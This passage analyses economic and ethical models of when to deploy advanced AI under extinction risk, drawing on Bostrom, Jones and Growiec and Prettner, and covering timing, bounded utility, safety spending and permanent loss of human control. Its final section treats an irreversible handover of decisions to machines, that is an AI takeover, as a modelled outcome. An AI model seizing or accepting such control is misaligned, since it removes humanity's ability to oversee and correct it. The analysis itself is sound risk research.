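The best launch date differs between old and young people. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent today and falls by 10 per cent a year, and a society has equal numbers of old people with 10 years left and young people with 60. Under the formula, the old do best to wait about four months and the young nearly 13 years. Maximising their combined life expectancy means launching after 4.2 years. If the years of the old count double because they are worse off, the best wait falls to 2.4 years.

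Bostrom argues that priority for the worst off generally favours an earlier launch of advanced AI. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and many cannot wait for better odds. Maximin over states of the world would rule out a launch, because a launch could kill everyone immediately. Priority for the worst off gives extra weight to the worst-off people, rather than to the worst possible state, and still takes into account the probability that the launch will fail.

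The argument also depends on who is worst off. Bostrom describes a "full cup" view, on which dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. The old would then have little to gain from a launch and the young a lot to lose, so the best date would be much later. Bostrom replies that people undervalue extra years because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

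Even if that reply succeeds, there is a second difficulty. Bostrom identifies the worst off by how their lives would go without superintelligence, but if a launch kills everyone, the people with the shortest lives are children. Someone who gives priority to whoever turns out worst off in each outcome would give great weight to a child killed at five, and so would have a reason to delay the launch.

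### When extra wealth adds little

Other models measure the benefits of AI mainly by how much people can consume. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that advanced AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent chance of human extinction each year. He asks how many years of this people should accept. The answer depends on the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption:

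v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) × c),

where u(c) is the utility of consuming c and u′(c) is the extra utility from a little more. Another year of AI costs 1 per cent of v(c) and yields 10 per cent more consumption, so people should continue until v(c) reaches 10. Standard figures for the value of life put a year at about 250,000 dollars in the United States, roughly six times average consumption, so v(c) starts at 6.

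With logarithmic utility, which has a curvature of 1, v(c) rises by only 4 when consumption grows 55-fold. Growth of that size takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 33 per cent. With a curvature of 2, and today's consumption set at 1, utility is 7 − 1/c and v(c) is 7c − 1. In that case v(c) reaches 10 after four and a half years, when consumption has grown by 57 per cent and the total risk is 4 per cent. With a curvature of 3, people should accept a total risk of only 2 per cent. If the risk were 2 per cent a year instead of 1, they should stop immediately in all three cases, because a year of life is already worth more than the growth.

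The function 7 − 1/c is bounded because it never exceeds 7, however large consumption becomes. Life today has a utility of 6, so even infinite wealth would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so enough wealth could justify any risk short of certainty. Unlike lexical priority, bounded utility still allows some risk for any gain.

Jones's simple model also assumes that consumption would not grow without AI. If consumption would double anyway, utility would reach 6.5, and even infinite wealth would justify a risk of at most one in fourteen. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) adds such growth to the model and finds that it weakens the case for accepting a high risk. Houlden also adds the option to pause and, after correcting a calculation error, reported that pausing is sometimes best.

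Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far more cautious result. They consider a benevolent planner who wants to maximise the discounted utility of consumption for as long as humanity survives. The planner must decide whether to develop transformative AI, meaning AI that can perform every economically valuable task better than people. They write utility as

u(C) = (C¹⁻ᶿ − 1)/(1 − θ),

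where θ is the curvature and C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum people need to survive. If θ is above 1, utility can never exceed 1/(θ − 1).

In the main case, the curvature of utility (θ) is 1.5, the planner discounts the future by 3 per cent a year, and AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year. The planner then accepts at most a 0.28 per cent chance of immediate extinction. With logarithmic utility (θ = 1), the limit is 45 per cent. When θ is 0.7, the planner accepts any risk short of certainty, because the welfare that follows success is infinite.

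Curvature alone can't explain the figure of 0.28 per cent, since Jones allows a 4 per cent risk with higher curvature and much slower growth. The calculation also depends on how close people already are to the upper limit of utility. Growiec and Prettner's published results fit a starting value of about 47,000 for C. If that is consumption in dollars, as it appears to be, the minimum people need to survive in their model is about one dollar a year. With θ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six for Jones. The last column below repeats their calculation with Jones's value.

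| Curvature | Value of a year of life in their model, in years of consumption | Highest acceptable risk in their model | Highest acceptable risk if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

People who valued a year of life at 430 years of consumption would spend nearly everything they had on safety, and actual people plainly do not. So the 0.28 per cent figure deserves little weight as a limit for ordinary people. Growiec and Prettner could reply that humanity should be more averse to extinction than individuals are to their own deaths, since others survive when one person dies. That may justify a limit well below 16 per cent, but someone would have to argue for a particular number. Their more general claim still holds, because high curvature makes the planner much less willing to risk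 extinction for growth.

### Longer lives or a longer future

Jones finds that large risks can be worth taking, even if utility is bounded, if AI also makes people live longer. This is because extra years of life don't lose value in the way that extra consumption does as people get richer. For example, suppose that utility is 6 a year now and can't exceed 7, and that people have 40 years left. Unlimited wealth would raise their lifetime utility from 240 to at most 280, which justifies a risk of up to 14 per cent. If AI also doubled their remaining years to 80, their lifetime utility could reach 560, and the limit would rise to 57 per cent. With Bostrom's 1,400 years, the limit would be about 98 per cent.

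This brings Jones close to Bostrom, but it changes little for Growiec and Prettner's planner, who values humanity's survival and consumption. The total is the same whether the same people live for 1,400 years or later generations replace them. Growiec and Prettner also consider whether AI might prevent extinction from other causes, such as pandemics and nuclear war. That would favour developing it, but they think the danger from AI itself is probably several orders of magnitude greater than the danger from those causes.

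Counting humanity's survival instead of individual deaths also changes how long to wait. Suppose the only aim is to prevent human extinction, and other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing it each year. If the risk from a launch is 50 per cent today and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is about 38 years, compared with 9.4 in Bostrom's simplest timing model. An earlier success might have saved billions of the people who would die during those years. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they make existential catastrophe less likely, so his new result depends on counting only people now alive.

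### Paying to make AI safer

Someone who rejects these limits on acceptable risk may still support spending heavily to reduce it. Growiec and Prettner consider a case in which nobody can stop the development of AI. With logarithmic utility, 3 per cent discounting and 30 per cent growth, their planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction.

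In this case, the future after a success is worth about 692 units of utility, so a 10 per cent chance of losing it lowers expected utility by about 69. If people consume only a fraction f of what they otherwise would, they lose −ln f units each year, or −ln f/0.03 in total. The two losses are equal when f is 0.125, which means consumption falls to an eighth of its current level. For the planner, this is a temporary setback, because at 30 per cent growth consumption would recover in about seven years, although living on an eighth of today's consumption would be disastrous for many people now alive.

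Growiec and Prettner conclude that humanity spends far too little on AI safety. They estimate the value of complete safety, but not how much spending would reduce the risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) models the effect of spending on risk and counts only people now alive. American agencies value a life at about 10 million dollars, so avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth 100,000 dollars per person, which is more than annual output per head.

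In Jones's main case, there is a 1 per cent chance of extinction after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's output would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of output each year for the ten years. If the risk is 0.5 per cent, the best share is 8.3 per cent, and below about 0.24 per cent, under his equation the best share is zero. Jones finds that at least 1 per cent of output is worth spending in most of the cases he considers. The exceptions mostly combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it.

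Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They think democratic governments could not base their policies on the interests of distant generations, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

People who disagree about whether to build advanced AI can therefore agree on spending money to make it safer. Unlike maximin, expected utility gives them a reason to spend even if no amount of money can rule out a disaster. How much to spend still depends on whether the spending reduces the risk.

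### Surviving without control

None of these models measures permanent loss of human control itself. They define disaster differently, and they would also account for any survivors differently.

| Model | Whose welfare counts | Main benefit of success | Survivors without control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | People now alive | Longer and better lives | Count as alive |
| Jones | People now alive, in his later paper | Wealth and perhaps longer lives | Have no separate place in the model |
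| Growiec and Prettner | Humanity, for as long as it lasts | Faster growth | Count as nothing if the AI is misaligned, and fully if it is not |

Bostrom's probability of disaster covers only deaths. He adds that the highest acceptable probability of a misaligned superintelligence could be higher, plausibly 100 per cent, because some or all people might survive it. If people who lost control still lived the 40 more years they could otherwise expect, launching superintelligence could not lower anyone's life expectancy in his simple model, however likely it was to end human control.

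The result is very different if machines could keep people alive in misery. Suppose people who lost control would live for 1,400 years, each as bad as an ordinary year is good. Launching would then be better only if the chance of losing control were below 49 per cent, or below 9 per cent if each of those years were ten times as bad. The medical progress that makes success so valuable in the model could also make failure much worse than death.

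Jones values the danger by the deaths it would cause. He cites the survey of AI researchers as evidence of how large the danger is, but the survey's question also covered severe disempowerment. Using those answers in his model therefore means counting disempowered survivors as dead.

Growiec and Prettner count permanent disempowerment as a form of doom, but their best outcome is also an AI takeover. They argue that growth can't accelerate to 30 per cent a year unless people hand over the most important decisions to machines, because human decisions are too slow. They expect this handover to be irreversible. If the machines share human goals and keep adjusting to what is good for people, the planner counts people's consumption in full, even though those people have permanently lost control by the definition used here.

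Such models can easily include the value of control. Suppose people who lost control would lose a fraction k of the value of their lives, even if they lived in comfort. For the planner, losing that fraction for certain is as bad as a probability k of immediate extinction, because either one multiplies the value of success by 1 − k. The highest acceptable risk of extinction is therefore also the highest acceptable value of k when there is no risk of extinction. With a curvature of 1.5 and a year of life worth six years of consumption, the planner should refuse even a perfectly safe takeover if control accounts for more than 16 per cent of the value of life. In Bostrom's simple comparison of 40 years with 1,400, control would have to account for more than 97 per cent for the planner to refuse.
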